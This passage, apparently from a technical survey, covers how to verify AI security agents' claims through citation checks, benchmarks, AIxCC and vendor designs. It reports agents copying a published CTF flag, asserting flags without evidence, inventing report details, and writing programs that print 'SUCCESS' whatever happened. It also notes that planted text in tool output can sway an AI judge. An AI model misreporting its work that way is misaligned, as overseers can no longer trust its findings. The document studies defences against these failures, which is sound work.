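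Models can also be less critical of reassuring evidence than of alarming evidence. Liu and Gao (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026) asked models to look for vulnerabilities in code and gave them an analysis program's notes, some of which were false. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the notes that falsely reported a missing safety check, but only 28% of those that falsely reported a check was present. The false reassurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, depending on the model, while false alarms never lowered accuracy significantly.

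When Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. They then used one call to check the notes and a later call to judge the code, with the refuted notes marked as contradicted. On new examples with false reassurances, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by 6 points, which could be due to chance. Telling a model to treat the notes as unverified seemed to help at first, but the improvement did not recur on new examples.

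In the ExampleHTTP finding, C7 is the claim that host .11 is not vulnerable. A judge should check it as carefully as C3, in a separate call. If C7 is wrong, a vulnerable server stays running, which is worse than the afternoon an administrator would waste on a wrong C3.

The report a judge reads may also sway its verdict, as *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) points out. The instructions in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) address this by telling the judge to inspect the evidence itself and never to credit a task just because the agent claimed to have done it. The judge must also cite evidence for its own verdict, so software can run integrity checks on those citations too. These instructions don't protect the judge from misleading text that the scanned server's owner may have planted in the tool output. Exact checks should therefore run outside the model, and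 the judge should not be able to override their results.

### What to do when a check fails

When a citation or claim fails a check, software can reject it, weaken the claim to what the evidence supports, or send it to a person. The right choice depends on how it failed.

| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The record doesn't exist | C1 cites R-071 | Reject the citation and let the agent correct it |
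| Someone altered the record | The hash of R-017 doesn't match | Reject every citation to R-017 and alert a person |
| The output contradicts the claim | "Host .11 reported 2.4.1" | Reject the claim |
| The output is silent | "An attacker can take over .10" | Downgrade to "untested" |
| The claim goes too far | "The scan proves that .10 runs 2.4.1" | Downgrade to "reported 2.4.1" |
| The answer depends on judgment | ".10 is at high risk" | Send to a person |

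A claim can be true even if its citation is wrong. Das and colleagues gave three models the evidence from an Android phone. A small Llama model reported all 27 facts it was supposed to find, but got none of the 135 required citations right. Software that deleted every claim with a bad citation would have deleted all 27 facts.

Letting the agent retry can also lose information. When *Epistemic Guard* finds a claim that no successful tool call supports, it can ask the model to rewrite its reply. On 60 live sessions, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 good ones. Seven of these false alarms were sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed". An agent that reported the timeout on .12 might be asked to rewrite its reply and remove that sentence, so the reader would never learn that the scan had missed a host. The harness should therefore keep the original wording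 and the reason for the rejection.

Strict rejection can also block legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues allowed one repair and then blocked the decision. The tests they added before the signing step stopped every attack that had got through, but also refused 11% to 46% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. Basu lets each organization choose whether a failure blocks a response, adds a warning or has no effect. A warning is usually better for a possible vulnerability, since blocking the claim could hide a real one.

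Downgrading a claim keeps it visible without presenting it as established. In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which looked for flaws in software tools that agents use, a model proposed a test and predicted its effect. The finding stayed "unconfirmed" until an analyst ran the test on an isolated machine and saw the predicted effect.

People don't always agree on whether evidence supports a claim either. Das and colleagues, all trained in digital forensics, labeled 612 claims from the phone reports and then labeled them again independently. The two sets of labels matched for 494 claims (81%), and the researchers had to resolve the other 118. A reviewer who overrules a check should record the reason and the passage behind it, so that the next reader can check the decision.

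## How often do AI agents cite enough evidence?

Software can check only the citations that an agent supplies. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents supply enough citations when investigating intrusions, rather than when looking for weaknesses. An agent searches a company's logs to work out what an intruder did, and its report must cite individual log records. Each attacker action in the report is comparable to a claim in a finding.

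### Investigating an intrusion

Wang and colleagues reconstructed 56 intrusions from published reports on advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that keep access to a network over a long period. Software then generated 16.4 million log records, fewer than 0.07% of them from the attacks. The researchers also made reduced versions of the logs, such as ones with only computer records or only network records, which gave them 370 cases. Because of the cost, they limited the main comparisons to ten of the 56 intrusions, so most of the results below come from those ten.

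The agent starts with three alerts, one from the intrusion and two from ordinary activity. It searches the logs and then submits a report that divides the intrusion into stages, each with its own citations. The software accepts a citation only if the agent's searches returned the cited record, so the agent can't invent records, though it can still leave some out.

### Sufficient evidence sets

A sufficient evidence set is a group of records that together establish a claim. This invented log follows one of Wang and colleagues' examples:

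```
L-1   process 4312 created the file help.page
L-2   process 4312 is ExampleHTTP   (computer's own log)
L-3   process 4312 is ExampleHTTP   (second monitoring tool)
```

Suppose the claim is that ExampleHTTP created the file. L-1 gives the number of the process that created it but not the program's name. L-2 gives the program's name. L-1 and L-2 together establish the claim, as do L-1 and L-3. An agent gets credit for citing either pair, but none for citing L-2 and L-3, because neither record mentions the file.

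With full logs, 70.1% of the actions that the records can establish need at least two records as evidence, and 63.4% can be established by more than one set of records. A benchmark that accepted any related record would therefore count too many actions as supported. When Wang and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.5 reports that way, the share of supported actions rose from 41.4% to 50.7%.

Some sets of evidence also have to satisfy a timing rule. Under one such rule, a claim that a machine contacted an outside server at regular intervals must cite at least three web requests spread over at least a minute, with the longest gap no more than twice the shortest. In one report, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited three requests with gaps of about 8,945 and 2,184 seconds, so the longer gap was 4.1 times the shorter. Its searches had also returned three requests with gaps of 4,457 and 3,569 seconds, which would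 have satisfied the rule.

### Three places to lose evidence

Wang and colleagues count the attacker's actions at four points:

- N is the number of actions in the intrusion.
- R is the number that the available logs can establish, which they call recoverable.
- O is the number for which the agent's searches returned a sufficient set.
- K is the number for which the report cites a sufficient set.

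The share of all actions that the report supports is then

K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O).

The first factor depends on the logs, the second on the agent's searches and the third on its citations. Suppose an intruder took ten actions:

| Point | Actions | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder did it | N = 10 | |
| The logs can establish it | R = 8 | 80% |
| The searches returned enough evidence | O = 6 | 75% |
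| The report cites enough evidence | K = 3 | 50% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3, or three actions out of ten. Improving citation would help most, since perfect citing would raise the result to six actions with no further searching. Keeping more logs would make at most two more actions recoverable, and the agent would still have to find and cite the evidence for them.

The benchmark's main score is K/R, here 3/8 or 37.5%, because an agent can't cite records that nobody kept.

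### Results for eleven models

The logs contained enough evidence to establish 81.8% of the intruders' actions in these cases. On average, the eleven models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of these recoverable actions but cited enough for only 25.0%, a little over half of what they could have supported from their own search results. Their reports therefore cited enough evidence for about 20% of all the intruders' actions.

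| Model, running in Codex | Retrieved enough (O/R) | Cited enough (K/R) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 52.5% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 49.6% | 27.7% |
| Four older MiniMax models, average | 22.3% | 6.2% |

Excluding the four older models would raise the figures to 56.9% and 35.7%. But even GPT-6-Astra, the best of the eleven models, left more than half of the recoverable actions without enough citations.

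The agents did more than look up the three alerts. With full logs, that lookup alone would have returned enough evidence for 16.4% of recoverable actions, while GPT-6-Astra reached 80.3%. Complete reports were very rare. Of the 43 cases with at least three recoverable actions, GPT-5.6-Sol cited enough evidence for every action in two, and no other model did so in any.

### Retrieved but not cited

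The benchmark counts a record as retrieved if a search returned its identifier, even if the search showed only a shortened preview of the text. Some of the gap between 44.3% and 25.0% could therefore come from records that the model never saw in full. Wang and colleagues checked this in an earlier set of runs with OpenCode, another coding agent. In 25 of 38 cases where the agent retrieved enough evidence but didn't cite it, the saved tool output contained the complete records. The researchers couldn't confirm this for the other 13.

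In one of these runs, a single search returned 22 records with complete evidence for five actions, but the report didn't cite enough evidence for any of them. Two testers in Yu and colleagues' experiment found similar omissions.

Agents did worse when an action needed two records:

| Records needed | Retrieved enough | Cited enough | Cited, as a share of retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60.1% | 42.8% | 71% |
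| Two | 28.1% | 11.6% | 41% |

GPT-6-Astra, the best model, retrieved enough evidence for 76 actions that its reports didn't adequately support. For 80.3% of those actions, it cited no relevant record at all. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 43.5%, so incomplete citations, such as one record of a pair, were a bigger part of its problem.

One GPT-6-Astra run shows how small the mistakes can be. The model retrieved enough evidence for all 13 actions and cited enough for ten. For one of the other three, it attached a necessary record to the description of a program instead of to a stage of the attack, where the record would have counted. For another, it cited the records of a program starting and loading a file, but not the record of the program ending, which the rule also required. The searches in this run returned only 152 different records, so a harness could have listed the uncited ones and prompted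 the model to review them before submitting the report.

Misplaced citations explain little of the gap overall. In the harness comparison described next, counting citations from most other parts of the report raised scores by only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

### Does it help to cite more?

Wang and colleagues also ran MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. One was Ref-ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls.

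| Harness | Retrieved enough | Cited enough | Citations per supported action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42.8% | 29.6% | 7.1 |
| Claude Code | 38.1% | 27.1% | 8.2 |
| OpenCode | 39.8% | 29.6% | 8.2 |
| Ref-ReAct | 36.5% | 32.3% | 15.0 |

Ref-ReAct retrieved the least but scored highest, partly because it cited about twice as many records. Its reports contained 975 citations to ordinary background activity, compared with 245 to 306 for the others. When the researchers randomly removed citations so that all reports on a case had the same number, Ref-ReAct scored lowest, at 14.2% compared with 20.7% for Codex.

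The main score does not penalize irrelevant citations, although a reviewer has to read them. An agent that cited every record it retrieved would have a perfect K/O, but its report would be nearly useless. The differences between the harnesses are also small enough that choosing different intrusions could reverse them.

### A stable average can hide lost evidence

To find out how agents cope with fewer logs, Wang and colleagues compared reports based on full logs with reports based only on endpoint logs, which come from the computers themselves. They included only actions that either set of logs could establish. The share with enough citations fell from 27.5% to 25.9%, a drop of just 1.6 points. But the reports often supported different actions. Across eleven models and 41 actions, the 451 results were:

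| | Enough citations with endpoint logs | Not enough with endpoint logs |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough citations with full logs** | 80 | 44 |
| **Not enough with full logs** | 37 | 290 |

Of the 124 results with enough citations under full logs, 44 (35.5%) no longer had enough under endpoint logs. Another 37 results gained enough citations, which offset most of this loss in the average. A gain doesn't make up for a loss if the lost action is the one that shows which machine needs repair.

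According to the query audit, the agent's searches no longer returned a sufficient set in 32 of the 44 losses. In the other 12, the searches returned one, but the report didn't cite it.

The 44 losses can't all be attributed to the missing network logs, because the comparison uses one run per model on each version of a case, and an agent may cite different records when it repeats the same investigation. In another of the benchmark's conditions, which removed only ordinary background records, 21 of 81 supported results (26%) still lost adequate citations. This is only a rough guide to the variation between runs, since the two comparisons cover different cases, but it suggests that such variation could account for much of the 35.5%.

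The causes differed, however. After the removal of background records, only five of the 21 losses came from searches that didn't return the evidence, compared with 32 of 44 with endpoint logs. Missing network logs probably made the agents search worse. In one Ref-ReAct investigation with full logs, a search of a computer's records returned the evidence that a web server program had created a file. With endpoint logs, those records were still available, but the agent searched a missing web log and never found them.

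The average also hides opposite changes in individual models. With endpoint logs, GPT-5.6-Luna's score rose from 24.4% to 43.9%, while MiniMax-M3 lost 10 of its 19 supported actions and gained none.

### Enough records, wrong statement

A report can cite enough evidence for an action and still describe the action incorrectly. The main score pools all the citations attached to the stages of an attack, so a report can get credit for an action even if the relevant records are attached to different claims. Traceability is a stricter standard because it requires each claim to be linked to the records that support it.

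The wording of a report can also go beyond the records it cites. One report claimed that a program made contact every ten minutes, but the two connections it cited were almost 75 minutes apart. Another described a command that someone had typed on a local machine as an attack through a web server.

### Right answers without a demonstrated attack

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents reached correct answers in capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must recover hidden text called a flag. The paper's system, CTF-ABACUS, analyzed 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four benchmarks.

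The system puts an agent's actions and results in order and finds where the flag first appeared. A model judge then looks for the first action that exploited the target. If that action came before the flag, the system counts the answer as demonstrated. Between 62% and 87% of recovered flags were demonstrated, depending on the benchmark.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags in all:

| How the agent got the flag | Share |
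|---|---|
| It carried out an attack that exposed the flag | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, and people confirmed the derivation | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Most of the unsupported answers (151) came from flags that the agent could read without an attack, and only 17 came from recall or an outside source. In one of those 17, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organizers' published solution and copied the flag. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it had to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and still gave the correct flag. Like the lucky guess about host .12, these answers were correct but had no evidence from the target to support them.

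When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for attacks that the agent had carried out, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 points, and the models' ranking changed.

A simple keyword test on the command that first produced the flag couldn't replace the full trace. Its F1 was only 0.28. It raised a warning on 29.0% of the answers without a demonstrated attack and 28.2% of those with one, so its warnings barely distinguished the two groups. A command that prints the readable text in a program, for example, can be part of a careful analysis or can simply reveal a flag that someone left there, depending on what the agent did beforehand.

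Whether a tool's output supports a security finding can depend on the steps before it. The output "logged in as administrator" supports a takeover claim if it follows a successful test of the flaw, but not if the tester gave the agent the administrator's password at the start. A citation to that line alone would look the same in both cases, so a claim about an attack may need to cite several steps in order.

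### How reliable are the labels?

A model decides whether an exploit took place, so security researchers checked its labels by judging 92 attempts again without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the demonstrated solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated ones. If those rates held for all the answers, the share with a demonstrated attack would fall from 72.9% to about 70%.

Human reviewers also checked all 127 cases in which the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning. They judged that the model had validly derived the flag in 115 cases, recalled it from training in nine, guessed it in one and taken it from information leaked into the run in one. They couldn't classify the remaining case. A rule that rejected every flag that didn't appear in tool output would have caught the nine recalled flags but also rejected the 115 valid ones.

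Claim C3 in the ExampleHTTP finding is a derivation too, but the claims it follows from cite tool output.

### ALERT-BENCH: an empty search as a reason to stop

Security teams also use agents to decide which alerts need a person's attention. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH to test this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. An agent receives one alert, searches the surrounding logs and either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst. The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day scenario, 225 of them related to an attack.

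The first tests covered five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design, ReAct, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Harder alerts may also produce more empty searches, so the empty searches may not have caused all of these errors.

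Asking the models to review their own work made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The models often reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA around an append-only log, the Investigation Ledger. Ordinary software runs each search and records whether it found records, found nothing or failed. One model proposes a decision and cites ledger entries to support it. A second model, which has no access to the first model's reasoning, checks the proposal against the ledger. A third model makes the decision or requests more evidence. Dismissing an alert requires stronger grounds than escalating one.

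AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and its F1 was 0.958, compared with 0.371 to 0.744 for the five earlier designs. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, while the earlier designs sent 8.5% to 14.0%. In a second scenario, it missed one of 20 attacks because a search returned only the original alert and all three models accepted that as enough evidence.

It isn't clear how much the ledger contributed, because every tested version of AIDA had one. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first model working alone with the ledger reached an F1 of 0.917, close to the full system's 0.952, so the two reviewing models may account for only a small part of the improvement. The first model's instructions also included a warning that a lack of other suspicious events doesn't make an alert harmless, and this warning, rather than the ledger, could explain much of the gain.

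ALERT-BENCH scores an agent's decision but not its citations, so an agent that escalates a real attack for the wrong reason, or cites an irrelevant ledger entry, gets full credit. The researchers also haven't tested whether the ledger helps analysts review a decision.

### LEGION: details without sources

In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) of the security company Legion Security tested AI agents' investigations of 74 attack scenarios in simulated companies. The benchmark scores whether the agent's searches found the attack events and whether its report contained the expected conclusions. It also scores the report's indicators of compromise, details such as the addresses and domains an attacker used.

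With GPT-5.5, five agent designs gave these results:

| Measure | Range |
|---|---|
| Attack events that the searches surfaced | 89–97% |
| Expected conclusions in the report | 91–96% |
| Attacker's indicators in the report | 82–88% |
| Reported indicators that were really the attacker's | 61–72% |

The reports contained most of the right answers, but 28% to 39% of the indicators they listed didn't belong to the attacker. A company that blocked every listed address could cut off legitimate services. The agents had more trouble with slow attacks and with theft by employees using their normal access, because no single event in those cases looked clearly malicious.

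The report format calls for evidence but not for citations to log records. A model judges whether each expected conclusion is present, and its instructions require specific details such as an address, a time or a tool result. The judge receives the report and the list of expected conclusions but not the logs, so it could not detect that an agent had reached the right conclusion but invented the number of files an intruder downloaded. Amouyal and colleagues agreed with the judge in 98 of 100 cases, which shows that it recognizes the expected conclusions, but not that the details in the reports are real.

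### Four meanings of evidence

The benchmarks would treat a true statement without a citation quite differently:

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for a true statement without a citation? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, APTInvestBench | Citations that include a sufficient set of records | No |
| Milner and colleagues, CTF-ABACUS | A trace with a real exploit before the answer | Yes, if the trace shows the exploit |
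| Tsegai and colleagues, ALERT-BENCH | The right decision about an alert | Yes |
| Amouyal and colleagues, LEGION | Attack events in the searches, and correct details in the report | Yes |

GPT-5.5 scored very differently on two similar tests, partly because they count evidence differently. In LEGION, its searches returned 89% to 97% of attack events. In APTInvestBench, it retrieved sufficient evidence for 57.9% of recoverable actions and cited it for 41.4%. LEGION gives credit for each event separately, while APTInvestBench often requires two or more records for one action. LEGION's agents could also look up addresses in a threat database that draws on the benchmark's own list of attack indicators, which makes the right events easier to recognize.

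Only APTInvestBench measures whether a reader could check a report from its citations, and it covers intrusions rather than vulnerabilities. A vulnerability finding may need fewer log records, but it often also needs other kinds of evidence, such as a vendor's notice.

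## When is genuine tool output not enough?

The ExampleHTTP finding could be wrong even if every citation in it passes its checks. Host .10 reported version 2.4.1, and the vendor lists versions before 2.4.3 as affected. But companies that distribute other people's software often patch an old version without changing the version number it reports.

Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, takes security fixes from newer software releases and adds them to the older versions its customers already run, a practice it calls backporting. For example, version 2.0.43 of the Apache web server fixed several flaws in 2.0.40 but also changed how add-on modules connect to the server, so anyone who upgraded would have had to recompile their modules. Adding only the fixes to 2.0.40 avoids that work. But scanners that check only the version number then report flaws that no longer exist.

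Suppose host .10 got its copy of ExampleHTTP from a supplier that does this:

```
What the scanner saw           ExampleHTTP 2.4.1
Installed package on .10       examplehttp 2.4.1-7
Supplier's security notice     fix from 2.4.3 added in 2.4.1-5
```

Claims C1 and C2 are still true, but C3, that .10 runs a version with the flaw, is false. C3 depended on the assumption that the vendor's list also covered the supplier's modified copy. An administrator can discover the mistake without attacking the server by comparing the full package number on the host with the supplier's notice. Red Hat publishes such notices in a form that scanners can read.

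### Output that looks like success

Output can also mislead when an agent is testing a flaw rather than reading a version number. *Agentic AI Pen Testing* (Kaplan, 2026) describes agents that treat an error page or a redirect as proof that an attack worked. A web server may return status 200, which means "OK", with a page that reads "access denied". An agent that looks only at the status will count this genuine response as a success. Kaplan runs Synack, which sells human-reviewed testing, so he has a commercial interest in pointing out such errors.

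*AI Pentesting Without the Noise* (Conde, 2025) describes two unsupported findings from the security company Ethiack's own agent. In the first, the agent found what looked like an attack script in a job description on a Jenkins server and reported that an attacker could store scripts there. The logs showed that the agent had only read existing text. In the second, the agent inferred from uneven response times and permissive redirects that it could make a server contact internal systems, but it had no evidence of reaching one. A second model rejected both findings after reading the full logs.

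Decoy systems are harder to detect. Some organizations run a honeypot, a machine that imitates vulnerable software to attract and observe intruders. If host .10 were a honeypot, it could report version 2.4.1 and then let a takeover test succeed. Repeating the test would give the same result, so the tester would have to ask the owner what the machine is for.

The target may also return text that someone wrote to influence an AI agent, such as a statement that the host is already fixed or that a test has succeeded. The harness would store the text faithfully, and a claim that quoted it would pass an integrity check. The record is good evidence that the server returned those words, but not that they are true. Such text is much less likely to affect the result of a test that ignores the wording and measures an effect on the system.

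### Who decides whether the test worked?

Reproduction means running a test again to see whether the reported effect recurs. It needs a control, a similar request that should fail, because a server that returns status 200 to every request will do so on the second run whether or not the flaw exists. If the control also succeeds, the result isn't evidence for or against the flaw.

Controls are especially useful when the evidence is a delay, as in Conde's second example. Suppose a server that isn't vulnerable responds slowly to one request in ten. By chance, the test request will be slow and the control fast 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9). If the delays are independent, three such pairs in a row would occur less than 0.1% of the time. The delays may not be independent, since a busy server can be slow for minutes.

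The model should not decide the result. It often writes the program that demonstrates the flaw, and that program can contain a line like this:

```python
print("Takeover of 192.0.2.10: SUCCESS")
```

The harness would run the program, store its output and compute a valid hash. The record would be genuine tool output, but it would come from the model's own program, which would print the line even if host .10 were switched off. An independent test must measure something that the model can't produce just by writing text.

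| Independent test | What it detects | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-error detector | The program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't | The detector covers other kinds of error |
| Unique token | The target returns or sends a random value that only a successful test could obtain | The agent obtained the value some other way |
| Change of state | An account, file or permission differs before and after | The user had the right to change it |

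AddressSanitizer is a widely used detector that developers build into a test copy of a program. It reports memory errors, such as using memory that the program has already released. The harness should build the test copy itself so that the model can't replace the detector or its report.

A token can work through a callback, in which the target contacts a server that the testers control. Ethiack uses callbacks to check for some flaws and a real browser to check whether a script opens a dialog. A callback shows only that something made contact, so the testers must also confirm that it was the target and not the agent's own machine. Kaplan warns that even contact from the target doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the path. He requires a verifiable change, such as access to data or a new privilege.

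### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public trial of independent tests took place in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, a US defense research agency, ran this competition for automated systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The organizers planted flaws in real C and Java projects, and seven teams' systems looked for them without human help.

Under the AIxCC (2025) rules, a system proved a flaw by submitting the input that triggered it, along with the settings needed to build and run the software. The organizers ran the input themselves. It had to cause a crash reliably, and the fault had to be in the project's code rather than in the small test program that fed it the input. The proof required no written explanation, so a persuasive report couldn't earn points.

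A rejected proof lowered the team's score. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the penalty in *SoK* as mild for occasional mistakes. A system with half of its submissions correct on a challenge lost 6% of its points on that challenge, and one with 40% correct lost 13%. But Theori lost 16.3 points to penalties and finished third instead of second.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. These results show that software can judge hundreds of automated submissions by their effects. They are weaker evidence of the models' contribution, because Zhang and colleagues later found 34 of the 63 flaws with ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs and watches for crashes.

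A failed reproduction may mean that the test was wrong, and some systems discarded valid proofs for this reason. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second execution. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran it only once got no crash and discarded it. Another flaw, an integer overflow, needed a detector other than AddressSanitizer. Several teams had included that detector, but only Trail of Bits' system handled the flaw correctly.

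Counting crashes can also hide flaws. In one program, systems that grouped crashes by function treated five separate memory errors as one because the errors differed only by line number.

### A repair can pass the test and still be wrong

A test that no longer crashes is not enough to support a claim that a flaw has been repaired. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws and working proofs to two AI agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. The researchers built each repaired program, reran the proof and ran the project's own tests. Two experts then inspected the repairs that passed.

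| Agent | Repairs that passed every automatic test | Wrong on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (45.6%) |

Some repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others changed what the program did in ways that its tests didn't cover. In each case, the record "proof no longer crashes" was genuine, but it didn't support the claim that the repair was correct.

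### Test cases at Mozilla

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the company adopted a similar rule for Firefox. In early experiments, Mozilla asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and look for flaws, but this produced too many false positives to be practical. The newer system has the model write a test case and run it. If the suspected flaw doesn't reproduce, the system can drop it before an engineer works on it.

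Firefox 150 included Mozilla's fixes for 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It gives no false-positive rate for the system, so these figures don't show how many findings its engineers had to reject.

Mozilla rates a flaw high when AddressSanitizer reports certain symptoms, and it generally doesn't build a working exploit, so the ratings don't mean that it demonstrated 180 attacks. Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to get through them. Mozilla prefers to assume a flaw with these symptoms is exploitable, because a mistaken "not exploitable" could leave users at risk and because the time is better spent finding and fixing more flaws. A traceable finding should therefore cite the detector's report and the rating rule separately.

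The record should also include the conditions of the test. Some of Mozilla's test cases assume that an attacker already controls the part of Firefox that displays web pages, and the model may alter that part's code to simulate this. One test case also alters the color picker to imitate a user's choice. These are legitimate ways to test the remaining protections, but someone who saw only the crash could think that visiting a web page was enough to cause it.

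Counts of flaws depend on how a company publishes them. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found flaws in Firefox 150 under three CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each flaw, and warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. The same caution applies to the 81 previously undisclosed Firefox flaws in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), since a count of flaws leaves out any reports that turned out to be wrong.

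### How many of Anthropic's findings were real?

Anthropic has published a false-positive rate. In earlier work on Firefox, it scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 unique reports, not all of which proved relevant to security. It then used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

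Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of the suspected vulnerabilities rated high or critical. They tried to reproduce each flaw and judged its severity again. Before reporting a confirmed flaw, Anthropic checked whether a fix already existed.

| Result of the assessment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but not confirmed as high or critical | 493 | 28.1% |
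| Not a valid finding | 165 | 9.4% |

Overrated severity was about three times as common as a false finding. Reproducing a flaw therefore removed most of the doubt about whether it existed, but someone still had to judge how severe it was. These rates may differ for the 4,450 high and critical candidates that nobody had assessed, because Anthropic doesn't describe the assessed group as a random sample.

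Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Of the 2,736 findings listed, 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn. Garrity therefore questions the 91.4% true-positive rate that Anthropic was reporting by then.

The withdrawals are inconclusive. They make up 55% of the 449 findings that were fixed, withdrawn or marked as duplicates, but only 9% of the whole ledger. Most of the other findings were still waiting for a maintainer, and withdrawing a bad report may take less time than repairing a real flaw. The ledger was also incomplete, since it counted 202 patched findings while Anthropic's dashboard counted 421.

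Garrity's severity figures are harder to explain by timing. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of the five findings reported for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which covers progress to November 2, calls every crash or hypothesis a "candidate" until someone triages it. Anthropic also warns that reviewers can mistakenly confirm or reject a finding, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

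### Two vendors' designs

Commercial and open-source testing tools now include similar rules. The following descriptions come from the products' makers.

Pentest-AI, an open-source tool for testing web applications, treats each finding proposed by a model or scanner as a candidate until it is proven. Separate software, which the developers call an oracle, repeats the test and compares it with a control. One such test sends a request with a header that falsely marks it as trusted. The oracle confirms the finding only if the server returns restricted content with the header and refuses the same request without it. Only the oracle can change the label to "verified", so a finding for which the tool has no suitable test remains a candidate.

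A verified finding includes the oracle's requests and the responses it judged, and another user can rerun the check. The saved proof has no signature, so the developers tell users to rely on rerunning the check, which works while the target is still available and unchanged.

ProjectDiscovery puts more emphasis on the evidence a reader receives. Each finding from its product, Neo, includes the web requests and responses, the exact input and steps for repeating the test, and screenshots where they apply. Neo also keeps terminal logs from the tools it ran. After a repair, it tests again and reopens the issue if the flaw returns.

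ProjectDiscovery doesn't describe a control request or a separate program that checks whether the attack succeeded, so the reader may have to judge that from the responses. Pentest-AI checks this automatically, but only for flaws its oracles cover. The two approaches would work well together.

### When a test can't settle the question

Some tests would harm the system they examine. In bug-bounty programs, where organizations pay outsiders for valid reports, Pentest-AI doesn't send input designed to crash or exhaust a target, and it skips tests that would leave a script where other users might load it. Testers can sometimes use a copy of the system instead, but the copy may differ from the original. Sims points out in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them* that a plausible demonstration doesn't show that the flaw exists in the deployed system, where the affected feature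 may be switched off.

Targets also change. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. If an administrator updates host .10 on Tuesday, a test on Wednesday can't show whether Monday's finding was wrong. Testers can usually reinstall an old version of open-source software, but for a company's live server, the original record may be the only evidence left.

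Intermittent faults need repeated runs. If a fault appears at random in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A single run will usually miss a fault that appears in 5% of runs, but 100 runs have a 99.4% chance of showing it at least once. If 100 runs show nothing, a fault could still appear in up to about 3% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. More runs won't help if the test never creates the conditions the fault needs, such as two users acting at the same moment.

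Findings about policy or configuration often have no effect to reproduce. If a company requires its servers to keep access logs for 90 days and host .10 keeps them for 30, the evidence is the setting and the rule. A permissions test can show that one user opened another's file, but someone has to know whether the company meant to allow it.

Pentest-AI's developers warn that a scan with no verified findings doesn't assess everything an application does. Failed attacks are more informative when the record explains why they failed. In its logs, Mozilla saw models repeatedly try a route out of Firefox's protections that earlier researchers had used, and fail because a change to the browser's design had blocked it. These failures are good evidence that this route is blocked, but they don't show whether other routes are.

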